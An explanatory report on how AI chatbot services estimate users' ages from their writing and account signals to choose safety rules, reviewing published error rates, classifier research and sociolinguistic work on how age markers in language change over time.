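# Age classifiers that read text, and how changing slang and style affect the safety rules they trigger

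## How AI services use estimated age to choose safety rules

Some AI services apply stricter safety rules to children than to adults, so they have to work out which users are children. They usually ask for a date of birth at sign-up, but a thirteen-year-old who wants the adult version can enter a false one. Passport checks would be harder to fool, but every adult would have to show identity papers to use a chatbot. Some companies instead estimate age from how a person uses the service.

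An age classifier is a model that estimates a user's age, or the probability that the user is under 18. The service uses this estimate for policy routing, which means choosing a set of safety rules based on an attribute of the user, in this case estimated age.

AI services estimate a user's age partly from language. Teenagers and adults tend to write about different things and in different ways, and a model can learn the difference from examples. But young people's language keeps changing, and people keep some habits of speech into adulthood and drop others. A classifier trained on one year's teenagers may misclassify the next year's. Working out how serious these errors are and how to detect them is a problem partly in machine learning and partly in sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between groups of people.

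### From signals to rules

An AI service estimates a user's age from signals, which are anything it can observe about the account, such as the words in the messages, the hours of use and the age the user gave. A classifier combines these signals into a score. A score of 0.73, for example, means an estimated 73% chance that the user is under 18. The service compares the score with a threshold, a cut-off chosen in advance. With a threshold of 0.5, an account that scores 0.73 gets the rules for minors and one that scores 0.31 gets the rules for adults. The rules change what the user sees, for instance by making the chatbot refuse a sexual role play that it would engage in with an adult. A user who thinks the estimate is wrong can usually appeal by proving their age.

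A missed minor is a person under 18 whom the system treats as an adult, such as a fifteen-year-old who signed up as 22 and mostly asks for help with code late at night. A flagged adult is a person of 18 or over whom the system treats as a minor, such as a teacher who spends every evening on eighth-grade algebra. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also flags more adults. Only a better classifier or better signals can reduce both errors at once.

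Services are also less likely to notice when they mistake a minor for an adult, because the minor has no reason to report it, whereas an adult mistaken for a minor may well complain after being refused.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has the best-documented system of this kind. OpenAI announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). In a statement on teen safety, freedom and privacy, it said it would estimate age from how people use the product and, where there was doubt, "default to the under-18 experience". The rollout on consumer plans began on 20 January 2026, but came later in the EU. Notebookcheck pointed out in August that OpenAI was still promising a European rollout "in the coming weeks" in its help article, the same wording as in January.

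OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published with the rollout, lists signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, gives an overlapping list that also includes the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI presents both lists as examples, so the model may use other signals too.

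Text is therefore only one signal among several, and its weight is not public. Topics are the only item on either list that plainly comes from what people write. Neither page mentions slang, spelling or style, but the model may still use them. This limits what outsiders can conclude about ChatGPT. If the model relies mostly on account history and time of day, changes in teenage vocabulary would hardly affect it. If it relies heavily on topics, it has a different problem, because the games and singers that distinguish fourteen-year-olds this year will have changed in three years.

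A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight to the teen rules, but a user who gives an adult age may still get them, because the system treats the stated age as one piece of evidence among others and can overrule it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* lists three things that can trigger the teen rules: the age information on the account, a verified age and the age prediction.

OpenAI's teen protections have expanded over the year. In January they mainly limited content, reducing exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, material promoting extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fuller version, launched on 18 August 2026. It steers homework requests towards a tutoring mode, reminds users to take breaks, and bars the chatbot from using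 romantic language or implying that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and get alerts in some high-risk situations. Accounts under the teen rules see no advertising.

Besides deciding whether the chatbot writes a violent story, the classifier's output now affects the tone of the conversation, how the chatbot handles homework and what the company earns from the account.

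OpenAI can update its age prediction for an account, which can move the account to the teen rules even after a long time under the adult rules. When this happens, the account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, handles verification and asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

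Re-scoring can catch minors the system missed at first, but it also means that a user's classification is not final until their age is verified. OpenAI says it continuously refines the model, so a new version could presumably reclassify someone whose writing and login times have not changed.

### Claude

Anthropic has no teen version of its chatbot, Claude. Users must be at least 18, so the only routing decision is whether a person can use the product.

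Anthropic has users confirm that they are adults when they set up an account. According to its post on user wellbeing, classifiers then flag conversations in which a user gives an age under 18, and the company reviews the flags and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The post also said Anthropic was developing another classifier for "more subtle conversational signs" that a user might be underage, an announcement Gizmodo dates to December 2025. This second classifier is more relevant to this report than anything OpenAI has described, because conversational signs are text. These subtler signs may go out of date, unlike a direct statement such as "I'm 14".

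A user whose account Anthropic has disabled can get it back through Yoti, an age-verification company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the options are a selfie from which Yoti estimates age, an ID document, or Yoti's own digital ID app. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Another check uses app store data instead of language. New laws in certain US states require app stores to verify ages and share them with developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says that Claude's mobile app uses this information to turn minors away.

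Mistaking an adult for a minor therefore has different consequences on the two services. On ChatGPT, the adult stays under teen rules until they verify their age, while Anthropic users can lose access to their account until they pass the check.

### What is known about accuracy

Very little has been published about how often these systems misjudge age, considering how many people they sort. The most specific number comes from the press. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic chats, and on worry inside the company that minors would get into it. The report said that the age system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives this as the rate "at one point", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against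 erotic mode* as the rate "at times". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* drops the qualifier and says the feature gets minors wrong 12% of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will be completely foolproof.

Engadget and The Decoder both report that roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% miss rate would mean about 12 million missed minors if it applied to all of them. Neither account says which minors the 12% refers to. Suppose that 80 of every 100 minors give their real age and are placed under the teen rules automatically. If the system misses 12 of the 100, all 12 come from the 20 who lied, so it misses 60% of those who lied. If the company instead measured the 12% only on minors who had given a false age, the classifier is much better,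 missing 12% of that group rather than 60%.

The miss rate also leaves out adults wrongly flagged as minors, so it isn't enough on its own to judge a classifier. A system that flagged every user would miss no minors but would wrongly flag every adult. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who had been put in teen mode. These complaints show that such errors happen, but not how often.

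Later in March, Business Today (2026) and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) both put the system's error rate at over 10%. OpenAI had dropped the erotica plan by the time the Axios article appeared. It is unclear from either article what this rate measures. It could be the earlier 12% figure rounded down, or a share of all users, which would be very different. OpenAI again responded that it was in line with the industry and was continuing to improve accuracy. When the teen experience launched in August, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, still listed the detection of teenagers with false ages as an unknown.

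On 7 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, published a risk assessment of ChatGPT. The assessment covered more than 4,000 prompts, most of them unrelated to age prediction. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an article by the institute's Geoffrey Fowler (2026), gives the most detail on the age-prediction tests. It reports that over one week, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account switched to the teen rules. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot's reply referred to that age, remarking on how differently people develop at 13, but the accounts remained under the adult rules.

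This is a striking result, and I think most readers would have expected the last step, at least, to work.

It shows that the chat model and the routing system are separate, because the chat model can register a user's age while the routing system keeps the same rules. It also shows that explicitly stating an age does not reliably change which rules apply to an account within days. On Claude, according to Anthropic's description, the same sentence would at least be flagged for review.

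The test can't be used to estimate how often the classifier misses real teenagers. If the 12% miss rate applied to these accounts, and each miss were independent, the chance of missing even two accounts in a row would be 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4%. So either the classifier is worse than the March figure, or the test accounts were unlike the accounts behind that figure. There is good reason to suspect the second, because every test account carried a false adult age and the testers were playing a role. A week is also a short time for a system that uses account history and patterns of use. All the test accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute's full assessment. Fowler responds to the point about time by arguing that seven days is a long time for a child to spend under adult rules, and that OpenAI should either identify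 teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks first.

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence. Before publishing its findings, it showed OpenAI a draft for factual review.

The assessment also shows that correct routing helps only as much as the rules themselves do. On accounts with the teen rules, ChatGPT refused sexual role play. But on prompts that clinicians had judged to warrant a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of responses, down from 33% before the August launch. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new rules may not have caused the drop.

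### An invented service with round numbers

Since no company has published both error rates, the example here is a made-up service with 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors. Its classifier works mainly from text. At launch, it catches 88% of the minors, which matches the March report, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. The 5% rate and the share of minors are assumptions.

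| Users | Under minor rules | Under adult rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

The service misses 12,000 minors and wrongly flags 45,000 adults as minors. The error rate for adults is less than half the rate for minors, but there are nine times as many adults, so more of them are misclassified. About a third of the accounts under minor rules (45,000 of 133,000) belong to adults.

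The table also shows why "an error rate of over 10%" is hard to interpret. This service misclassifies 12% of minors, 5% of adults and 5.7% of all users, and a journalist could report any of the three as its error rate. A service that never flagged anyone would be wrong about 10% of these users because it would miss every minor.

These figures are from launch, when the classifier was reading the same kind of writing it learned from. Three years later, the thirteen-year-olds on the service are those who were ten at launch, and the seventeen-year-olds from launch are twenty and have kept only some of their old writing habits. If the language changes and the model does not, the 12,000 and the 45,000 may change too.

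## What in a person's writing reveals age

How much those errors change depends on which age markers the classifier relies on. An age marker is a word, spelling, topic or habit of style that is more common at some ages than at others. Some markers appear in every message but reveal very little about age, while others are almost enough on their own to determine it, but most people never use them.

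### Common markers and rare ones

The most telling marker is a direct statement of age, but people seldom make one. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected full ChatGPT histories from adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and used a language model to label the personal information in 1.24 million messages. About a third of the messages contained personal information, and only 1.5% of those gave an age, or roughly one message in 200 overall. No minors took part, so the rate among teenagers could be different. Minors who gave a false age at sign-up are the ones a service most needs to find, and they have a reason not to reveal their real age. A statement such as "I'm 14" may also come from a short story or a quoted text message rather than describe the writer.

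Software can easily find people's ages when they state them. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026), a study of 13 years of young people's posts on Reddit, inferred users' ages with regular expressions, which are text search patterns such as "I'm" followed by a number. The study also shows that what young people write about differs by age group, most sharply on sex, intimacy and relationships.

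These topics are part of a larger group of markers called life-stage content, which is whatever a person mentions because of where they are in life. Teenagers bring up homework, exams and parents who confiscate phones, while adults bring up rent, shifts and children of their own. Life-stage content is much more common than stated age. Job and education was the largest category in Zaman and Garimella's count, at a quarter of the messages with personal information, or about 9% of all messages. But other people use the same vocabulary. Teachers and parents also write about school, and university students also sit exams. Life stage is also a poor guide to whether someone is legally an adult, since a seventeen-year-old and an eighteen-year-old may be in the same classroom.

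Slang, spelling and punctuation are the signs of age most people think of first. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) lists habits that earlier studies had found in younger writers, including stretched words ("niiiice") and more capitals, slang and internet acronyms. A 2013 TIME article, *Niiiiiiiiice*, reprinted a quiz in which the researcher Dong Nguyen asked readers to guess the ages of the people behind two tweets. One was "AS LONG AS YOU LOVE ME <3" and the other recommended an "interesting article about usability design on mobile search". Most readers can easily tell which writer is younger. These markers are common in casual writing, but a teenager who wants help with an essay may use none of them, and counts from a single year can't show which ones a person will keep into adulthood.

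Function words are the small grammatical words, such as "I", "the", "of" and "because", that people use whatever the subject. Younger writers refer to themselves more and use shorter words and sentences, according to the same list. Nearly every message contains such evidence, and it is hard to fake, but each word provides very little of it. In speech, the links between small words and age can also be unexpected. *Aged to Perfection* (2025), a study of conversational English, found "yeah like" typical of teenagers and "gonna" typical of adults. It also linked adults to talk of routine and obligation. A simple model using only the words placed speakers in the right age group 64% of the time. The groups overlapped, with no clear gap between teenagers and young adults where a cut-off could go.

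### A weighted word list

The simplest text classifier is a list of words with a number beside each. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, built one from the Facebook posts of 72,874 people who had given their age. The model works out what share of a person's words each listed word makes up, multiplies that share by the word's weight, and adds the results to a constant called the intercept:

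predicted age = intercept + sum of (weight of word × count of word ÷ total words)

A negative weight lowers the estimate and a positive one raises it. Suppose the intercept is 24 and someone writes the ten-word message "ugh my mom took my phone until exams are over". All the weights here are invented.

| Word | Share of the message | Weight | Effect in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ugh | 0.1 | −20 | −2.0 |
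| my | 0.2 | −5 | −1.0 |
| mom | 0.1 | −15 | −1.5 |
| exams | 0.1 | −30 | −3.0 |
| until | 0.1 | +10 | +1.0 |
| took, phone, are, over | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −6.5 |

The predicted age is 24 − 6.5 = 17.5, so the writer narrowly counts as a minor. If "payday", with a weight of +20, replaces "exams", the estimate rises to 22.5. The swap adds five years because that one word is a tenth of the message. In 1,000 words of writing, the same swap would add 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

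The model also ignores word order and who the words are about, so a teacher who writes about exams gets the same −30 for the word as the pupils who take them.

Sap and colleagues set the real weights with ridge regression, which looks for weights that predict the known ages well but penalises large ones, so that a chance pattern in a few people's posts can't dominate the estimate. It fits all the weights together because someone who writes "hair" is also more likely to write "brushing", and fitting each weight separately would count the same habit twice. Each word gets a single weight for all ages, which works badly for some words, such as "fiance", which is most common among people in their twenties and rarer among younger and older people. The list also leaves out any word that fewer than 1% of users wrote, so new slang doesn't affect the estimate until it has spread a little. The weights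 stay the same after training, but Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, measured shifts in word meaning on social media within a few years.

On 1,000 Facebook users outside the training data, the word list's age estimates were off by 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for guessing the average age, 23, for everyone. An error of three years is still enough to confuse a sixteen-year-old with a nineteen-year-old. On a sample spread evenly from age 13 to 60, the average error rose to 6.9 years.

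The list did much worse on blogs, where the Facebook weights were off by 5.8 years, barely better than the 6.1 from guessing an average age. They still ranked bloggers from young to old fairly well. Weights trained on blogs cut the error to 3.6 years. People write differently on different sites, so changing the platform removed most of the benefit even though no one's slang had changed.

### Early tests on blogs and tweets

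The blogs came from a collection that Schler, Koppel and colleagues had used in *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (2006) to compare the style and content of bloggers of different ages. Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus* lists 8,240 blogs by people aged 13 to 17, 8,086 by people aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 by people aged 33 to 47. Nobody in the collection is between 18 and 22. Gaps like this make the groups easier to tell apart, and this one leaves out the people a service with a cut-off at 18 would find hardest to classify.

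Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013), in *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, predicted Twitter users' age group, life stage and exact age. Their system did better than people on these tasks, though both had trouble with older users. Most changes in language came at young ages, which is encouraging for anyone trying to identify teenagers.

The 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues also compared people with an automatic system, but got a different result from the one a year earlier. In an online game, players read 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch Twitter users, 121 of them under 20, and guessed the person's age and gender. Removing implausible answers left about 42,000 guesses, or 210 for each Twitter user. Players who made at least seven guesses were off by 5.8 years on average, slightly better than the 6.1 years of a word-based regression much like Sap's. Averaging all the guesses for each user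 reduced the error to 4.8 years. Nguyen and colleagues point out that 20 to 40 tweets is not much for an automatic system to work with.

The players tended to underestimate the ages of users in their late twenties and older, and their error grew with the user's age. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that working adults feel the most pressure to use standard language, which makes a forty-year-old hard to distinguish from a thirty-year-old.

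Players also tended to overestimate the ages of young writers. This mistake matters more for safety rules, because a system that guesses 19 for a 16-year-old misses a minor. It is also hard to remove through training, since guessing near the middle of the range keeps the average error low when there is little evidence.

### Language models that reason from cues

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can use the context that a word list leaves out. Developers can describe the task in a prompt instead of assigning a weight to each word, and the model can write out its reasoning before it answers.

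*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) includes a clear example of such a prompt. The researchers wanted only Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to select them in steps. The model first extracts clues, such as a mention of school or of being a minor. It then scores each clue from 1 to 5 for how strongly it indicates a teenage writer and discards those below 4. It answers yes if several strong clues remain or if the writer states a teenage age. The researchers instructed it to ignore all slang and informal language.

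On the message about the phone, a model with these instructions might score the confiscation 4 and the exams 3, since university students have exams too, and ignore "ugh". One strong clue isn't enough, so the answer is no, whereas the word list gave 17.5. If the same person later asks how to persuade their dad to sign a school trip form, there are two strong clues and the answer becomes yes. If they instead say their mother confiscated the phone twenty years ago, the first clue disappears, a correction the word list can't make.

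Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used the same model with a less strict rule. They treated direct statements of age as strong evidence, mentions of school and parents as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts the model flagged as teenage were labelled that way (precision), and it found 74% of all the posts labelled teenage (recall). Nobody verified the posters' ages, so these figures measure agreement with the labels rather than with actual ages.

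Both prompts instruct the model to give slang little or no weight. If the model follows that instruction, changes in slang should affect such a classifier less than one that counts words.

### Detecting minors in dialogue

The most detailed recent test of this approach is *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026). It presents a system for services that have only the conversation to work from, without account data or verified identity. The team created 8,328 Chinese dialogues to develop and test the system, basing about half on anonymised requests for psychological help and the rest on school textbooks and adult courses. They deliberately made the adults hard to distinguish from minors, for example by including university students whose worries sound adolescent.

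The system first decides whether to infer age at all, because guessing the age of everyone who mentions a school would mean profiling people without cause. It infers age only when the request concerns the age or minor-related risk of someone in the conversation. A single school-related word or an emotional outburst isn't enough. If the request qualifies, the system then decides whether the speaker is a minor or an adult.

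For the second decision, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) has to tie each cue to the current speaker and back it with words from the dialogue. A parent's remark about a child's exam, for example, isn't evidence that the parent is a child. Strong cues take priority, and weak ones, such as conflict with family, count only if several fit together and nothing stronger contradicts them. The model also gets up to three similar training dialogues for comparison, but may not treat their content as evidence about the current speaker. If the evidence is insufficient, the system labels the speaker an adult, so it misses children who reveal little. Zhang and colleagues note that this label doesn't verify adulthood, and that a real service could ask a question or apply a more cautious rule instead.

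A second language model repeatedly proposed changes to the instructions. The researchers' software kept a change only if it passed checks on a separate set of dialogues. One check required that the change not lower F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Of 25 changes proposed over three runs, 11 passed.

The final test used 1,665 dialogues, half with minors and half with adults:

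| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Same model with a direct prompt | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The encoder is a smaller language model that Zhang and colleagues trained further on the labelled dialogues. The full system improved on direct prompting mainly by wrongly flagging fewer adults. The published rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 52 of the 832 adults, compared with about 149 for direct prompting, and missed about 80 minors, compared with about 98. When the researchers removed the similar cases and other context, the system caught slightly more minors but wrongly flagged about 118 adults.

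The precision of 0.94 would drop on a service where minors are a small share of users. With one minor for every nine adults, as in the hypothetical service described earlier, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.62, so nearly four in ten flagged users would be adults.

The system also misses some cases when it first decides whether to infer age. On a separate set of 192 requests, it recognised 86% of those that called for age inference, up from 72% before Zhang and colleagues revised its description of when to act. The age classifier would never have run on the other 14%, however accurate it was.

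Every dialogue used for training or for choosing between versions of the system contained an explicit life-stage cue. None of the test dialogues stated an age or life stage directly, and their scenarios came from different families. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a system developed on explicit cues can handle implicit ones. The encoder may have done so badly because it could learn to look for explicit statements, which the test didn't contain.

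The test is hard and useful, but it doesn't compare teenagers from one year with teenagers from a later one, so a high score is no evidence that the system would still work on the next birth cohort. The dialogues are also synthetic, and invented teenagers may mention clues to their age, such as exams and curfews, more clearly than real ones do.

People find some of these dialogues difficult too. Zhang and colleagues gave 40 of the test dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult, to 50 adults in their twenties. The average participant got 72.6% right, but accuracy on five borderline dialogues was 55%, close to chance. The full system scored 60%, 77.5% and 65% in three runs on the same 40, so it did no better than the average participant, although it scored 0.92 on the whole test. A majority vote of the participants did better than both, at 87%, excluding two dialogues where the vote was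 tied, both of which had speakers who were minors.

### Tests on real writing

Results on real users' text are weaker. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users openly described themselves, then had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, use the remaining messages to place 1,057 of the users in one of four age brackets. Its F1, averaged over the brackets, was 0.51. A much smaller conventional model that used measured features of the text scored 0.48, so the language model was only slightly better at predicting age, though it was much better at predicting the user's country.

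The language model correctly identified 69% of the users aged 18 to 24 and none of the 59 aged 45 or over. Its written explanations suggest that it missed older users because it tended to treat current interests as a sign of youth. For example, it placed people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in younger brackets. On a service that routes users by age, the same error would flag some adults as minors. Since the youngest users were 18, the test can't show how well the model would separate minors from adults.

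Language models can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a teenager's writing to an adult. In a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers on happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which person wrote which. The 17-year-old wrote carefully and formally, ending "I am unsure if I am happy". The 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Claude Fable 5 identified the teenager's answer in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults in 38 of 42.

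When Lee removed the three labels and asked for an age, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right only a third of the time, and Claude Fable 5 fell to 26%. Lee accepted estimates within three years, so even a guess of 20 counted as right, although a service would apply adult rules to a 20-year-old.

Three answers on one topic can't show how often models make this mistake, and Lee chose them because their styles contradict the stereotypes. But they show that a formal style can hide a teenager's age, and people often write formally when they want help with schoolwork. Context also changed the results. Telling the models that the answers came from a community college exam cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy across the three answers from 94% to 69%. Reminding them that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%.

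For five of the six models, stated confidence either had no detectable link to accuracy or was higher when the model was wrong. A service that compared such a score with its threshold would be sorting users almost at random.

The setting also affects how well simpler models predict age. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained basic classifiers to tell whether Reddit commenters were under 25. Compared with always guessing the more common age group, the classifiers improved F1 by 0.26 in r/ftm, a forum for transgender men, but by only 0.15 in r/vegan.

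### People of the same age write differently

Some of these errors would remain even if language never changed. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert distinguishes chronological age (years since birth), biological age (physical maturity) and social age (based on life events). Nguyen and colleagues use her distinction to argue that language reflects a person's social position more closely than their chronological age. A sixteen-year-old who has left school to work in a garage may write like a twenty-year-old colleague, while a nineteen-year-old who lives with his parents and is retaking his exams may write like a schoolboy. A classifier that judged their social ages perfectly would still apply the wrong rules to both, because the law uses date of birth.

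One person's style also varies with the audience. A girl may write "omg helppp" to a friend and a polished paragraph to a teacher, and nobody knows in advance which style she will use with a chatbot. Many requests, such as "Convert 40 miles to kilometres", contain almost nothing personal and could come from someone of any age.

Age predictions improve with more text, but the gains are small beyond about 100 posts. Sap and colleagues tested a word list trained on Facebook and blogs with different numbers of posts per person. The correlation between predicted and true age was 0.83 with all of a user's posts, 0.82 with 100, 0.69 with 20, 0.45 with five and 0.16 with one. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for 69% of the variation in age with all the posts and less than 3% with one. In Zaman and Garimella's study, when the language model reached the right age bracket,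 it typically needed 70% of a user's history to do so, compared with 5% for country.

Facebook posts aren't chat messages, so a chatbot company might need more than 100 of them or fewer. A new account starts with none.

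## Age-grading, generational change and communal change

A count of who writes "bruh" this year can't show whether today's teenagers will drop the word at 20 or still use it at 45. If each generation of teenagers takes it up and then drops it, it will remain a sign that the writer is a teenager. If today's teenagers keep it and younger people don't take it up, it will eventually be a sign that the writer is in their forties.

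Sociolinguists faced this problem long before age classifiers existed. They often want to know whether a language is changing but have recordings from only a single year.

### Labov's four patterns

William Labov, one of the founders of modern sociolinguistics, sorted the possibilities by whether individuals change as they grow older and whether the community changes over the years. Sankoff and Wagner (2006), in *Age-grading in retrograde movement*, give a version of his scheme:

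| Pattern | Does the individual change? | Does the community change? | What a survey at one date finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | No | No | All ages alike |
| Age-grading | Yes | No | A rise or fall with age |
| Generational change | No | Yes | A rise or fall with age |
| Communal change | Yes | Yes | All ages alike |

In age-grading, people change how they speak as they get older, but the community's language stays the same because each generation makes the same change. For example, children might stop saying "Mommy" at about ten, and their own children later do the same. In generational change, people keep the language of their youth, and the community's language changes as the young replace the old. In communal change, people of all ages change together, sometimes very quickly, as when they started saying "COVID" within a few months in 2020.

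A single survey can't separate age-grading from generational change, because both produce a difference between young and old. But if a marker identifies fourteen-year-olds today, in ten years it will still identify fourteen-year-olds if it is age-graded, and twenty-four-year-olds if it is generational.

### Apparent time

Sociolinguists have usually assumed that differences between age groups at one moment reflect generational change over past decades, an approach called apparent time. For example, Boberg, Henderson and Mundie (2024) asked Canadians whether "drama" rhymes with "gamma" or "comma". Among people aged 55 and over, 52% chose "gamma", compared with 19% of those aged 30 to 54 and 8% of those under 30. In apparent time, the "gamma" pronunciation is disappearing. An older survey supports that interpretation, since 83% of respondents in Ontario chose "gamma" in the 1950s.

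The apparent-time method assumes that speech settles after adolescence. If it does, a seventy-year-old today still talks roughly as teenagers did in the 1970s, and comparing age groups in a single survey shows how speech has changed over the decades. But if people switched to "gamma" in middle age, the same percentages could recur in every generation without any change in the community's speech. Sankoff and Wagner therefore call apparent time an interpretation of the data that needs support from other evidence.

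That support has to come from real-time evidence, meaning language recorded at two or more dates. A panel study re-records the same people, while a trend study samples the same community again, using new people of similar ages and backgrounds. A panel study can show that a woman speaks differently at 45 than she did at 32, but not whether her whole city changed with her. Researchers can measure change across the city with a trend study, though a steady average may hide individuals changing in opposite directions.

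Baxter and Croft (2016), in *Modeling language change across the lifespan*, collected studies of both kinds, on languages from Finnish to Brazilian Portuguese. In more than half of the cases where a community was changing, adults' usage shifted by no more than 10 percentage points after adolescence. Baxter and Croft chose the 10-point threshold themselves because most of the studies reported percentages without testing whether the differences were significant. Adults who shifted further usually did so in the same direction as the community. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, shifted over the years towards standard southern British English. Baxter and Croft knew of no case in which older adults had followed a change further than younger adults.

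So the assumption holds fairly well on average but is much less reliable for any particular word or sound, as two changes in Montréal French show.

### Two changes in Montréal French

In 1971, researchers recorded 120 French speakers in Montréal, chosen to cover different ages and social classes. In 1984, a second team recorded 60 of them again and added 12 younger people.

Montréal speakers were then switching quickly from an r made with the tip of the tongue to one made at the back of the mouth. Gillian Sankoff and Hélène Blondeau (2007) found that most adults kept their old r, but a sizeable minority changed along with the community. According to Sankoff and Wagner, about a third of the adults who mostly used the old r in 1971 mostly used the new one by 1984.

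The other change concerned the future tense. French speakers can say "I'll go back" with a single verb, *je retournerai* (the inflected future), or with the verb "to go", *je vais retourner* (the periphrastic future). In Québec the inflected form has been declining for at least 150 years, from about 38% of futures in nineteenth-century speech to about 20% in the twentieth. In 1971, younger Montréalers used it less than older ones, as apparent time would predict. Wagner and Sankoff (2011), in *Age grading in the Montréal French inflected future*, therefore expected the 60 people in the panel to use it as often in 1984 as they had in 1971. Instead, two-thirds used it more.

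Social class made a large difference. In the earlier analysis by Sankoff and Wagner, all seven speakers with the highest-status jobs had moved towards the inflected future. In 1971, some of the younger ones hadn't used it in any of the affirmative sentences that the study counted. The ten people with the lowest-status jobs hardly changed as a group. Sankoff and Wagner suggest that a disappearing form starts to sound formal and literary, and that older people of high status find this appropriate to their age and position.

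Panel members' use of the inflected future rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, which could have meant that all of Montréal had turned back to it. The project later checked this by comparing 34 people recorded in 1971 with 34 different people recorded in 1984, matched as closely as possible for age, sex and class. The 1971 group used the inflected future 15.5% of the time and the 1984 group 16.2%, practically the same rate. Greater formality in the second interviews doesn't explain the panel's rise, because careful speech was more common in 1971. So the panel members had changed as they aged, while usage in the community had stayed about the same, at least over those 13 years.

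Apparent time overstates the change in the inflected future and understates the change in the r. Suppose that today's seventy-year-olds used the inflected future 15% of the time when they were twenty and use it 20% of the time now, while today's twenty-year-olds use it 10% of the time. A single survey would suggest a fall of 10 points in fifty years, but the real fall among twenty-year-olds was 5 points. With the r, older people had moved part of the way towards the young, so the gap between them was smaller than the change that had taken place.

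### Zee and zed

A well-known case of age-grading in Canada is the name of the last letter of the alphabet. Canadians traditionally say "zed", as the British do, while Americans say "zee". In a 1979 survey in Toronto, two-thirds of 12-year-olds said "zee", but only 8% of adults did. A researcher relying on apparent time would have concluded that "zed" would disappear within a generation or two.

By 1991 those children were about 24. In a survey that year of the wider region around Toronto, 39% of people aged 20 to 25 used "zee", compared with 12.5% of people over 30. Chambers (2002), in *zee and zed*, concludes that Canadians pick up "zee" as children and drop it as they grow up. They learn it from American television, particularly *Sesame Street*, and from the alphabet song, in which "zee" has to rhyme with "tee". Children normally drop such forms without conscious effort, whereas American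 immigrants report changing to "zed" soon after they arrive because their "zee" draws comments. Complaints about "zee" are much older than television. In 1846 a man named Harris complained to a newspaper editor that teachers were telling children to say "ze". Chambers notes that newspapers still run alarmed stories about schoolchildren saying "zee", and expects this to continue.

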